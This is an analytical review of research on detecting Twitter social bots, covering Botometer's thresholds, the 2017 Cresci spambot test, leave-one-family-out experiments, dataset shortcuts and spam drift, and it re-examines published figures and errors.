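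In a more modest defense of Botometer, Yang and colleagues say that a score describes an account only at the moment of the query, that researchers should run the analysis straight after collecting tweets, and that nobody should use a score to call an opponent a bot. If users follow this advice, it answers the complaint that Botometer mislabels particular people. The website now also warns that scores may be wrong for inactive accounts, which were one of the main causes of false alarms in the German sample.

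The developers recommend labelling a batch of accounts from the discussion under study and choosing the threshold that works best on it. This answers the charge of circularity, because the batch can show how often the detector errs in that population, provided people can label the accounts correctly. Where labelling isn't feasible, they suggest trying several thresholds. This shows whether a conclusion changes with the threshold, but not which result is correct.

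Instead of using thresholds, they prefer to compare the whole distribution of scores in a discussion with that of a suitable baseline. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already advised against comparing distributions. In their data, the shape of the distribution varied between groups of humans, and also between mixtures with the same share of bots. A difference between two discussions may therefore reflect who takes part or what language they use, rather than how many bots there are.

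Yang and colleagues also accuse some critics of cherry-picking small sets of accounts with many false positives. The objection is fair for lists of Nobel laureates, which Gallwitz and Kreil themselves say can't show how a tool performs in real use, but it doesn't apply to a sample of every 2,500th flagged account.

Researchers do not always follow the developers' guidance. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites that guidance and acknowledges that the scores are imprecise, but still adopts a threshold of 0.5 on the grounds that this is the most common choice.

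The best reply to the sceptics is that some labels, such as those of bought followers and self-declared bots, don't depend on anyone's judgement of a profile. Ferrara cites a team that watched one online shop for two years and recorded 63,358 fake Twitter accounts for sale. Some later took part in coordinated campaigns, one of which stole at least $90,000. Fake accounts built to deceive do exist, though a shop can also sell hijacked accounts and ones that people run by hand.

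However, labels of this kind are a small part of Botometer's training data. Its developers list 37,575 bots in the data for the 2022 version. Bought followers and self-declared bots make up at most about 16% of them, counting every bought follower in cresci-2017. Nearly half are pronbots, which few people would mistake for humans. The criticism of the labels is therefore weakest for crude spam and bought followers, and strongest for disguised accounts in political discussions, where annotators had only a profile to go on and may have had opinions about what it said.

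## The 2017 test of established detectors on social spambots

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci and colleagues tested whether Twitter, paid volunteers or published detectors could find the Rome candidate's bots and two similar families, and found that they mostly couldn't. The team concluded that detectors built for older bots fail on social spambots and that the way forward is to analyse groups, but their data supports the first conclusion much better than the second. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* still treats the Rome study as the start of modern research on the subject.

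### The accounts and their labels

The test used the social spambots and human accounts in the cresci-2017 dataset. The spambots included the Rome retweeters, the Amazon link spammers, and the Talnts bots. The Talnts bots spent months promoting an app for hiring artists. Most of their tweets were harmless, but they occasionally mentioned a real user and suggested buying the app's VIP version.

| Group | Accounts | Average year of creation | Tweets per account |
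|---|---|---|---|
| Rome retweeters | 991 | 2012 | 1,625 |
| Talnts promoters | 3,457 | 2014 | 124 |
| Amazon link spammers | 464 | 2011 | 3,057 |
| Humans | 3,474 | 2011 | 2,411 |

The team date the Rome campaign to 2014, but the city elected its mayor in May and June 2013.

The team labelled all three families by comparing accounts within each group. According to *Social Fingerprinting*, two postgraduate students labelled the Rome and Amazon accounts, and a doctoral student settled their disagreements. The paper reports how well the two students agreed as Cohen's kappa:

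κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of accounts on which they agreed and P_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.824 for the Rome group and 0.351 for the Amazon group.

The gap between the two kappas comes mostly from the share of bots in each group. About half of the Rome accounts were bots. If both students flagged about half, they would agree on 50% of the accounts by chance, and a kappa of 0.824 would mean they agreed on 91%. In the Amazon group, 89% were bots, so chance agreement would be about 81%, and a kappa of 0.351 would mean they agreed on 88%.

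Still, the students disagreed on 12% of some 520 Amazon accounts, or about 64, which is more than the 56 that ended up labelled as human. They could tell that most of the accounts were bots, but had trouble deciding which ones were human.

### Survival on Twitter

To see whether Twitter was removing these bots, the team waited years and then requested each account from Twitter's data service. The service returns one error code for suspended accounts and another for accounts deleted by their owners.

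| Group | Still alive | Deleted by owner | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Rome retweeters | 95.2% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts promoters | 96.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Amazon link spammers | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| yang-2013 spammers | 88.9% | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Prize scammers | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought followers | 25.4% | 1.1% | 73.5% |

Social spambot accounts survived at about the same rate as people's accounts, but for the Rome and Talnts bots this is partly a coincidence. Twitter suspended these bots more than 20 times as often as it suspended people, but people sometimes close their own accounts, while the bot operators closed almost none of theirs. Twitter evidently noticed something about a few of the Rome and Talnts bots, though it left more than 95% of each family alone. It suspended none of the Amazon bots.

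Twitter suspended 99 out of 100 prize scammers, though their accounts were younger than most of the social spambots, so age doesn't explain which accounts were suspended. The difference between traditional and social spambots doesn't fully explain it either, because nearly nine in ten of the yang-2013 spammers, traditional spambots dating from 2009, were still on Twitter.

Cresci later summarised this study by writing that platforms remove 60% of older bots and only 5% of newer ones. The 60% matches the pooled rate for the last three rows of the table, where Twitter suspended 2,647 of 4,451 accounts. Of the suspended accounts, 2,462 were bought followers. Excluding bought followers, Twitter suspended 185 of 1,100 traditional spambots, or 17%, which is still well above the rate for social spambots but much closer to it.

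Survival is also an indirect measure of detection. Twitter may have recognised some of these bots and chosen not to act.

### What the crowd could see

For the second experiment, the team recruited 247 Twitter users in 42 countries through CrowdFlower, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The contributors labelled 4,428 accounts as spambots, genuine or impossible to classify. At least three people judged each account, nobody judged more than 100, and the majority answer became the account's label. Contributors earned ten cents for every five accounts, and the experiment cost $410.

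The team mixed in 25 accounts that were easy to classify and kept only contributors who got more than 70% of them right. The spambots among these accounts were traditional ones, so the contributors who passed had shown some ability to spot traditional spambots.

The results exclude 142 accounts that disappeared or became private during the experiment. The traditional spambots in this test were two families that kept tweeting job offers.

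| Accounts | Number | Called spambots | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91% |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 24% |
| Humans | 1,377 | 110 | 92% |

The contributors labelled 24% of the social spambots and 8% of the humans as bots. Their 24% accuracy on the spambots is the same as recall, because that group contains only bots, and someone who labelled every account human would score 0% on it. Their balanced accuracy across the two groups was 0.58, slightly better than guessing.

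The crowd's small success varied by bot family. Contributors caught 51% of the Amazon bots but only 8.0% of the Rome candidate's bots. They also wrongly suspected 7.9% of humans, so they were about as likely to suspect a human as one of the candidate's bots.

The team also measured agreement among contributors with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges. It was 0.410 for human accounts, 0.186 for social spambots and 0.007 for traditional spambots. The team inferred that contributors had rarely agreed about the traditional spambots, despite usually classifying them correctly.

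A kappa near 0 means that mistakes were scattered at random instead of concentrated on a few hard accounts. Contributors can still agree often. Suppose each contributor recognises a traditional spambot 82% of the time, whichever account it is. The majority of three will then be right 91% of the time, as it was in the experiment. Any two contributors will agree on 70% of the accounts (0.82² + 0.18²), but chance agreement is also 70%, so kappa is 0.

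Cresci and colleagues concluded from the crowd's failure that annotators should compare timelines across a group of accounts, as the researchers themselves had done, instead of judging accounts one at a time. This is hard to dispute for the Rome family, since nobody looking at single profiles did better than chance.

### The detectors' results

The team then tested five detectors on two sets of accounts. By their description, each set was half bots and half randomly chosen humans, with 1,982 accounts in the Rome set and 928 in the Amazon set. They left out the Talnts bots, which make up 70% of all the social spambots. Those bots have only 124 tweets per account, so digital DNA would have had much shorter strings to compare.

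The researchers sent the accounts to BotOrNot's public service and rebuilt the other published detectors. They trained the classifier by Chao Yang's team on its original data, the yang-2013 dataset. The fifth detector was their own method, digital DNA.

| Judge | Rome: recall | Rome: specificity | Rome: balanced accuracy | Amazon: recall | Amazon: specificity | Amazon: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
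| Crowd | 0.080 | 0.921 | 0.50 | 0.509 | 0.921 | 0.72 |
| BotOrNot | 0.208 | 0.918 | 0.56 | 0.950 | 0.918 (printed as 0.981) | 0.93 |
| C. Yang et al. | 0.170 | 0.860 | 0.52 | 0.409 | 0.848 | 0.63 |
| Miller et al. | 0.358 | 0.698 | 0.53 | 0.306 | 0.654 | 0.48 |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.935 | 0.912 | 0.92 |
| Digital DNA | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.98 | 0.858 | 1.000 | 0.93 |

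On the Rome bots, three of the five detectors performed close to chance, including two supervised classifiers that had done well in their developers' own tests.

Chao Yang's classifier used features chosen to be hard for spammers to fake. On its original data, it caught about 84% of spammers and wrongly flagged 0.6% of other accounts. In the 2017 test, it caught 17% of the Rome bots and wrongly flagged 14% of the humans. Better disguises can explain the lower detection rate but not the extra false positives, because a bot that imitates people doesn't make real people look like spammers. The humans in this test must have differed from those in the classifier's training data, or the rebuilt features from the originals.

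### Two errors in the published table

The first error is probably a typo in BotOrNot's specificity on the Amazon set, which seems to have been printed as 0.981 instead of 0.918. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it must lie between them, but the published accuracy of 0.922 is below both the recall of 0.950 and the specificity of 0.981. A specificity of 0.918, the same as in the Rome set, fits both the published accuracy and the published precision.

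The second error matters more. Anyone can work out the share of bots in a test from three of its scores:

share of bots = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

For most of the rebuilt detectors, this gives a bot share of about 50%, as it should. For BotOrNot, it gives (0.918 − 0.734) / (0.918 − 0.208), or 26%, on the Rome set, and about 13% on the Amazon set with the corrected specificity. The crowd's figures imply 27% and 22%. Perhaps the team tested BotOrNot and the crowd on many more of the 3,474 human accounts than the other detectors.

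Recall and specificity don't depend on the mix of bots and humans, so the figures in the table above can be compared directly. Accuracy, precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation do, and the published table ranks detectors by all of them. On the Rome set, BotOrNot's accuracy of 0.734 looks far better than the 0.506 of Chao Yang's classifier, but with equal numbers of bots and humans, BotOrNot's accuracy would have been 0.563.

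The mismatch puts BotOrNot at a disadvantage on the Amazon set and changes the ranking. The middle column below shows BotOrNot's scores recalculated for a set that is half bots, using the corrected specificity.

| Amazon set | BotOrNot, as published | BotOrNot, half bots | Digital DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
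| Matthews correlation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On equal terms, BotOrNot did as well as digital DNA on this family. BotOrNot caught more of the bots, but digital DNA flagged no humans, an advantage that would matter more on a network where bots are rare. The published figures don't show this tie. Later researchers copied the table, including the impossible specificity, to compare these detectors with their own.

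### Why the clustering method did worst

The stream-clustering detector of Miller and colleagues caught at least 98% of spammers in its original test. In the 2017 test, its Matthews correlation was 0.059 on the Rome set and −0.043 on the Amazon set. The Amazon result was slightly worse than guessing, as the detector flagged 31% of the bots and 35% of the humans.

Cresci and colleagues attributed the poor result to the detector's text features, which made up 95 of its 126 features, because social spambots post text like everybody else's. This explanation fits the Rome bots well, since counting characters won't reveal a bot if people wrote its text.

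The explanation fits the Amazon bots less well. Wei and Nguyen (2020), in *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks*, read 100 random tweets from these bots and found that most contained links to outside websites, which the human accounts seldom posted. The bots also tended to use advertising words such as "awesome" and "fascinating", while people wrote "haha", "thank" and "happy birthday". The text therefore contained information that could help distinguish the bots from people, but counts of single characters lose most of it.

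Ordinary-looking text doesn't explain the false alarms either. The original system had wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 6.4% of normal users, depending on the version, while the rebuilt one flagged about a third. If the bots had only blended in, the detector would have missed them without flagging more humans. Many real people fell outside its clusters of normal use, either because the clusters described them poorly or because the rebuilt version's settings didn't suit them, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

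*TwiBot-22* reports that a second team's rebuild of the detector also performed poorly. Its accuracy was 77% on the whole of cresci-2017, but 76% of the accounts in that collection are bots, so a program that labelled every account a bot would have been almost as accurate. On a collection of accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections, its accuracy was 83.7%, and 84.0% of the accounts were bots. On the TwiBot-22 collection, where only 14% are bots, accuracy fell to 30%. The rebuilt detector was probably labelling most accounts as bots in all three collections.

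This detector came last even though it uses no labels. Avoiding labels is therefore not enough to detect social spambots, and the result also shows that the use of labels alone does not explain why the supervised classifiers failed. Cresci and colleagues had included the detector because methods that learn from labels ought to do worse than methods that don't if social spambots look like people when examined one by one.

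### Does only group-level detection work?

The two detectors that succeeded on the Rome family both compare accounts with one another, which fits Cresci and colleagues' argument that disguised bots can still be detected as a group. They may be right, but their test favored group-level methods in several ways.

The choice of bots may have favoured digital DNA, because the team had labelled bots by their resemblance to each other, which digital DNA also looks for. Any bot that behaved differently from the rest would probably have been left out of the bot half of the test. Suppose the candidate had also hired 50 bots from a second firm that varied their behaviour, and the annotators took them for supporters. Digital DNA could miss all 50 and still score a recall of 0.97, although its true recall would be 963 out of 1,041, or 0.93.

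The reasoning isn't completely circular, though, because the accounts were alike in more ways than the one the detector measured. The Rome bots were also recognizable because they retweeted the candidate within minutes, and digital DNA ignores the times of tweets. It also worked on this family with different alphabets. When the team built the strings from what each tweet contained, such as links and hashtags, the Matthews correlation was still about 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the original alphabet.

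Cresci and colleagues, who introduced digital DNA in a 2016 paper, also ran the 2017 test. The scores for digital DNA and the three rebuilt detectors are the same in both papers, so the 2017 comparison is not a second trial of the method.

The number of bots missed depended on how the team chose the cut-off. On the Amazon set, the unsupervised version, with a cut-off chosen from the curves of the test accounts themselves, missed 66 of the 464 bots. When the team used labelled accounts to choose the cut-off, the method missed 18. The team also mixed between 50 and 500 bots into samples of 5,000 accounts and found that the method worked better when there were more bots. An even split between bots and humans therefore favours the method, although the team argues that such a split can be realistic for a crowd gathered around one campaign.

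Ahmed and Abulaish deserve only part of the credit for the other success, because their method failed until Cresci and colleagues replaced its clustering program. Even then, the method could not process six of the Amazon bots because all their features were blank, and the team left those six bots out of the score. Counting them as missed would lower the method's recall from 0.935 to 0.922.

The evidence for group-level detection in this test therefore comes from one method that the team invented and another that they repaired. Digital DNA did much worse in an outside test, *TwiBot-22*, where its accuracy was 33.5% on the whole of cresci-2017 and 47.8% on TwiBot-20. Labelling every account human would have given accuracies of 24% and 44%, so digital DNA was probably flagging very few accounts.

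This result is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because the full collection mixes many families and the bought followers had tweeted only 58 times each on average, which leaves little to compare. The outside team may also have set the method up differently. Still, the result suggests that the excellent scores of 2017 depended on someone first gathering the accounts around a single campaign.

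The single-account detectors did well in some cases. BotOrNot caught 95% of the Amazon bots but 21% of the Rome bots, using the same features and training data. The training data came from honeypots that attracted spammers in 2009 and 2010. The Amazon bots spread links, as many older spammers did, whereas the Rome bots mostly amplified one man's tweets. BotOrNot probably caught more of the Amazon bots because they were more like the accounts in its training data.

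If so, a single-account detector should do well on the Rome bots once it has trained on them. Wei and Nguyen tested this with a neural network that processed only the text of tweets and did not compare accounts.

| Detector | Rome: recall | Rome: specificity | Amazon: recall | Amazon: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text network, trained on these families | 0.976 | 0.935 | 0.919 | 0.938 |
| Digital DNA | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.858 | 1.000 |

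The network was slightly worse than digital DNA on the Rome set and equally accurate on the Amazon set. Hays and colleagues later showed that a single yes-or-no question can separate most of the bots in cresci-2017 from the humans, so good scores on this collection are not hard to get. Such scores still show that the Rome bots could be recognised one at a time, although the 2017 classifiers missed them after learning from different bots.

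Digital DNA still has one important advantage in this comparison because it needed no labelled examples of the Rome bot family. The text network could detect these bots only after somebody else had found them.

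## Why high scores on known bots do not carry over to unseen ones

Researchers give two main explanations for why detectors miss bots they were not trained on. Cresci argues that bots evolved because early detectors worked: operators built better bots, and detectors trained on the old ones stopped working. He describes three waves: crude accounts until about 2011, then bots with more followers and more varied messages, and from 2016 bots that look more like people than like older bots. Yang and colleagues, who run Botometer, also write that bots evolve rapidly and that even the most advanced algorithms fail with outdated training data. Hays and colleagues blame the datasets. In their view, each one is a narrow sample gathered in a particular way, and a classifier learns the quirks of that sample.

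The explanations lead to different predictions. If evolution is the main cause, detectors should miss sophisticated new bots but still catch crude ones. If narrow samples are the main cause, a detector could miss any unfamiliar bot, even a crude one, and might also flag unfamiliar kinds of people.

### Distribution shift

Both explanations describe distribution shift, a difference between the accounts a detector was trained on and those it is used on. Shift caused by change over time is called drift.

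In a hypothetical example, an operator's server starts its spam program at 03:00 GMT every night. A researcher trains a classifier on 1,000 of this operator's bots and 1,000 people in Britain, most of whom are asleep at that time. The classifier learns to flag any account with more than a quarter of its posts between 03:00 and 05:00.

| Test accounts | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
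| More bots from the same family, British users | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A family that posts at 15:00, British users | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A family that posts at 15:00, Australian users | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The bots in the second row differ from those in the first only in their schedule. In the third row, the human users are different too. The hours the classifier flags fall in the early afternoon in Sydney, so it labels many Australians as bots and does worse than guessing.

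In use, a detector meets a mixture of known and unknown families. If u is the share of bots that belong to families absent from training, then

recall = (1 − u) × R_known + u × R_new

where R_known and R_new are the detector's recall on known and new families. With the figures above and half the bots from new families, recall is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.49. With a random split, u is close to zero, so the test score reveals almost nothing about R_new.

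### Leaving one bot family out

In *LOBO* ("Leave One Botnet Out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) set out to measure R_new. They gathered more than 1.5 million Twitter bots from some 20 families. To get real users for comparison, they started from one real user and collected the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those followed, and so on for up to four steps, on the assumption that people seldom follow bots. They represented each account by 30 features from its profile and tweets.

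Their best classifier, a LightGBM model, was 97.8% accurate on a random split. But three very large families supplied most of the bots, so the team also ran a balanced experiment with 500 bots from each family that had enough accounts, and an equal number of users. For each family, they trained one classifier with that family and one without it, and repeated this 100 times with fresh samples.

Average accuracy was 94% when the bot family was in the training data and 57.5% when it was not, but the two figures were probably not measured on the same accounts. The 94% seems to include human users and other bots, because it hardly varies from family to family and matches the classifier's accuracy on the whole mixed test. The 57.5% is recall on the missing family alone. In a second experiment by the same team, which allows a fairer comparison, average recall across the 13 families was 58% with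 no examples of the family in training and 92% with 256.

The team describe a similar average from their unbalanced data as almost as bad as random. That is too harsh, because a coin toss would also flag half of all real users, whereas their classifier flagged only about 1% of users on that data when it had trained on every family.

The average hides enormous differences, however. When left out of training, 98% of the "Bursty" bots were still caught. These were crude accounts that tweeted a few links to blacklisted sites just after creation and then fell silent. Recall was 62% for a network of bots that tweeted quotations from Star Wars novels and 49% for the Rome candidate's retweeters. It was only 2.2% for the yang-2013 spammers, 2.0% for a family that spammed job offers, and 0.71% for the Talnts promoters, which the 2017 test had omitted. (The paper's text swaps the labels of the Rome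 and Talnts families, but their sizes show which is which.)

Two of the better results are not true held-out tests. One is for a family of 721 fake followers, and the other is for a family of 624 from a single shop. The paper also lists groups of 33 and 64 accounts from two other shops. The three shops' accounts add up to exactly 721, so the largest family is almost certainly the other three combined. When either of the two large families was held out, many of its accounts therefore stayed in the training data as part of another family. Without these two results, average recall on unseen families falls from 57.5% to 52%.

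### A few examples can be enough

The team then returned a few members of the missing family to the training data and tested on the rest of that family. The table shows recall, in percent, for six families. The starting figures differ from those above because this experiment used a single sample of bots. The difference is a few points for most families but about 16 points for the Rome retweeters.

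| Bot family | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talnts promoters | 0.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Job-offer spammers | 4.0 | 85.3 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| yang-2013 spammers | 1.7 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Rome retweeters | 64.9 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 95.9 |
| Honeypot-caught bots (probable row) | 33.7 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 69.6 |

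The classifier missed almost all the Talnts bots before it was trained on any of them, but caught 72% after training on 8 examples and 95% after 32. So few examples could not have helped this much if the bots had looked like people on all 30 features, so the features already contained the information needed to catch them. The classifier had not learned to use that information from the other bot families. The Talnts bots must also have been very alike, since training on eight of them was enough to catch most of the hundreds of others.

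Detection of the honeypot bots improved much more slowly. A honeypot may catch bots from many operators with different habits, in which case eight examples would not represent the rest well. In a two-dimensional map of the features, these bots were mixed in with ordinary users, whereas the Star Wars and Bursty bots formed separate clumps.

Echeverría and colleagues write that detection of the honeypot bots showed no reasonable improvement, citing a row that rises only from 80% to 84%. That row is probably mislabeled, because the results include a family U that is missing from the list of datasets, and the last three rows match the list only if each label is shifted by one. If so, the row in the table above is for the honeypot bots, and the row that rises from 80% to 84% is for bots that attacked a journalist.

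The experiment has two other weaknesses. The learning curves measure only recall, so they don't show whether the added examples made the classifier mistake more people for bots. The team also downloaded the accounts again and lost any that Twitter had suspended, leaving only one of the 100 prize scammers. The test bots were therefore ones Twitter had failed to remove, and they may have been harder to detect than the original families. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) notes that little research has examined how long the bots in shared collections survive or whether results based on them can be replicated.

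### Shortcuts in the datasets

Echeverría's team showed that classifiers learn patterns that do not carry over to unseen bots. To find out what those patterns are, Hays and colleagues trained very small decision trees, with at most four levels of questions, on 11 public datasets. A person can read a tree that small and, if it matches a complicated detector, see what separates the bots from the humans.

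On cresci-2017, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" distinguished humans from bots with an accuracy of 0.98. The accounts that had used it were nearly all human. When Hays's team looked up some of them on Twitter, they found that each person had tweeted the word and then received an automated reply asking for more information. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) later confirmed in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that the supposedly random sample of humans had come from a project that used Twitter to detect natural disasters. The project had sent its question to these people because they tweeted about earthquakes.

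This rule would classify almost everyone on Twitter as a bot. A neural network trained on the same tweets could have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing. This weakens the evidence from the text network that Wei and Nguyen trained to find the Rome and Amazon bots, because it may have learned to recognise these particular humans.

On TwiBot-20, the best single question for telling bots from humans was whether Twitter had verified the account. It gave an accuracy of 0.82, five points below the best published detector that Hays and colleagues found. The dataset's creators started from well-known users, who tend to follow other verified users, and automatically labelled every verified account as human. The published scores are consistent with a rule that flags every unverified account as a bot. That rule would catch nearly all the bots but also flag about 40% of the humans. It works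 tolerably only because so many of the humans in this dataset are verified, which was never true of ordinary Twitter users.

The shortcut in caverlee-2011 is the account's creation date. Very few of its spambots were created more than a month before collection began in December 2009, perhaps because Twitter soon removed active spammers. A decision tree with two levels of questions reached an accuracy of 0.91. A classifier trained on this collection could therefore learn that accounts created around the start of 2010 are suspicious, which would not help it find spambots created in 2015.

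On most collections, the small trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy. The largest gap, 22 points, was on rtbust-2019, whose creators labelled bots by suspicious retweet timing. Hays's team didn't have the retweet times, so their tree couldn't use any shortcut the timing might have offered.

A simple rule can be a good one. If all bots differed from people in one obvious way, a single question about each account would identify them in any collection. Testing the rule on other collections shows whether it works beyond the first.

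### Leaving out a whole dataset

Hays and colleagues next trained random forests on nine collections and tested them on a tenth collection. The table shows balanced accuracy on test accounts from the nine training collections and on the tenth.

| Collection left out | Main source of accounts | Known collections | Left-out collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | A sample of Twitter's live stream | 0.78 | 0.52 |
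| rtbust-2019 | Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| TwiBot-20 | A crawl outwards from well-known users | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | Accounts that users said Botometer had misjudged | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | Accounts that tweeted about shares | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 | Honeypots | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | A crawl, with spammers found by blacklisted links | 0.83 | 0.62 |
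| midterm-2018 | Hashtags about the 2018 US elections | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | Bought followers and volunteers | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | Several spam campaigns and bought followers | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Six of the ten scores on left-out collections lie between 0.52 and 0.57, little better than guessing. The scores on known collections are also modest. In a related experiment, the team trained on one collection and tested on another, using only four counts that nearly all the collections record: followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. If they used the same four here, a detector with more features might do better on both known and left-out collections.

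The best results came from testing on bots that were also in the training data. The same 3,351 bought followers make up all of the bots in cresci-2015 and nearly a third of those in cresci-2017, so when either collection was held out for testing, these bots were still in the training data. Hays and colleagues attribute other good scores to similar methods of collection and labelling. That may explain the score of 0.77 on midterm-2018, but by their description this collection shares no accounts with the others, so the score could also reflect real success at detecting unseen bots.

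The 1,000 spammers in yang-2013 are also in cresci-2017, so the classifier had trained on these very bots, yet its accuracy on yang-2013 was just 0.32. Combined with the balanced accuracy of 0.62, this implies that it caught about 99% of the bots but also flagged about 75% of the humans. More sophisticated bots can't explain those false positives, and the bots in this dataset dated from 2009.

The humans in different collections were different kinds of people. A shallow decision tree that predicted which of six collections a human account came from had a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 by chance. For spambots from seven collections, the figure was 0.75, compared with 0.14 by chance. For instance, the Rome bots could be recognised by their Italian tweets, and the pronbots by the several tweets that most of them had liked. Adding more collections of spambots may therefore add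 isolated groups without filling the gaps between them.

Detectors can transfer poorly even within one collection. He et al. divided the accounts in the MGTAB collection into ten communities by their connections, trained detectors on one community and tested them on the others. Graph detectors trained in the ordinary way did not generalise well. Differences between research teams' methods can't be the reason, because all the accounts came from the same collection. Bots and people probably vary from one part of a network to another.

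A newer test mixes several possible causes. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023, whose bots are LLM-driven. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans. A random forest that used profile data scored 0.60 on TwiBot-20 but 0.23 on Fox-2023, well below what guessing would score. The language model RoBERTa, which processed only posts, scored lower than the random forest on TwiBot-20, at 0.49, but much higher on Fox-2023, at 0.80.

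The two detectors' ranking reversed on Fox-2023, whereas both should have done worse if each generation of bots were simply harder to detect. The team found that bots in recent datasets used more intense emotion and wrote more about politics and cryptocurrency, so bots could have changed. But different researchers collected the datasets from different places, so the comparison can't separate changes over time from differences in collection. Qiao and colleagues designed their method to cope with such differences, and it did better on both datasets.

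### Drift within one stream

To isolate change over time, researchers have to collect and label data the same way throughout. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Features Based Real-time Detection of Drifted Twitter Spam*, did this for ten consecutive days. They collected tweets that contained links and labeled them using a security company's database of malicious addresses. Their dataset had 100,000 spam tweets and 100,000 others for each day. They described each tweet with 12 features, such as account age and the number of digits in the text.

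A random forest trained on 20,000 tweets from the first day detected about 90% of the spam tweets in other data from that day, but below 40% by the ninth day. It still recognised more than 90% of ordinary tweets throughout. Differences between datasets could not have caused the fall, because all the tweets came from one dataset, with one collection method and one source of labels.

The average age of accounts that sent spam varied between 530 and 730 days, while for other accounts it stayed between 710 and 740. Chen and colleagues suggest that spammers were replacing blocked accounts. Replacing accounts can change the average a lot even if the spammer's tactics stay the same. For example, if three spam accounts are 2, 6 and 10 days old, their average age is 6 days. If Twitter removes the youngest, the average the next day is 9, since the two remaining accounts have also aged by a day. If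 the spammer then opens a new account, the average drops again.

The pattern on the ninth day also suggests turnover. The team used the Kullback-Leibler distance to compare each day's spam with the next day's. For the number of digits per tweet, the distance was at most 0.04 until the eighth day, then 0.46 between the eighth and ninth days and again between the ninth and tenth. The distance for links per tweet shows similar jumps. Spam on the ninth day was therefore unlike spam on the days either side of it, which fits one large campaign appearing and then stopping better than a gradual improvement in disguise, since that would not reverse overnight.

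Turnover alone could produce the whole drop in recall. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of spam from campaigns it trained on and 10% from new ones. Its overall recall falls to 40% once new campaigns supply 62.5% of the spam, by the formula given earlier:

0.375 × 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.10 = 0.40

In *Statistical Detection of Online Drifting Twitter Spam*, Liu, Zhang and Xiang compared a classifier trained on the first day with a control trained afresh each day. A decision tree trained and tested on the first day had a recall of 0.57. On the sixth day, its recall fell to 0.40, while a tree trained on that day's data reached 0.65. The first tree missed more spam because the spam had changed, not because it had become harder to detect.

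Liu's team belong to the same research group, and their ten-day collection appears to be the same one, so this is not a second independent case of drift. Both papers also study single tweets with malicious links, so they don't directly measure drift among social spambots, most of whose posts are harmless. The label source could also have contributed to the drift if the security company's coverage of new malicious links varied from day to day.

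Evidence over longer periods supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. *Hunting for Spammers* (2015) reports that the statistics of the spamming population had shifted significantly since earlier studies, and that retraining an old detector on newer data with the same features can make it effective again. However, it trained all the models it compared on recent data, so the poor performance of the original versions was expected but not measured. *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) followed botnets for three years and found that some appeared and grew, some were active only briefly, and others persisted. *Drifted Twitter Spam Classification Using Multiscale Detection Test on K-L Divergence* also treats the problem as a change in distribution, and retrains its classifier when a statistical test detects one.

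### Which explanation fits better

The evolution Cresci describes, in which bots become steadily more human-like, does not explain why detectors miss crude bots. In the clearest case, people recruited online recognised 91% of traditional spambots from two families that tweeted job offers, but Echeverría's classifier caught only 2% of one such family when that family was left out of training. The classifier also missed almost all of the yang-2013 spammers, which were even older.

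In 2018, the same team checked Botometer on up to 1,000 accounts from each bot family and counted how many scored above 0.5. Botometer flagged 99% of the Talnts bots and 92% of the Rome bots, but only 2.75% of the crude Bursty bots. It had caught just 21% of the Rome bots in the 2017 test. The most likely reason for the improvement is that its developers had since added the cresci-2017 bots to the training data. Whether Botometer had trained on similar bots seems to have mattered more than how sophisticated the bots were.

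The dates of Cresci's waves are also a problem. The third wave supposedly began in 2016, but the Rome campaign had taken place by 2014, and the average Amazon bot account was created in 2011. These bots may have been better disguised than those in older collections without belonging to a later generation. Operators with different aims could have been running crude and sophisticated bots at the same time.

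Narrow samples explain much more of the evidence, including the missed crude bots, the classifiers that flagged most of the humans, and the rapid recovery after a few examples. They also explain why a single question can be nearly perfect on one collection and useless elsewhere. But quirks in how researchers build datasets can't explain why recall fell within one stream that Chen's team collected the same way every day.

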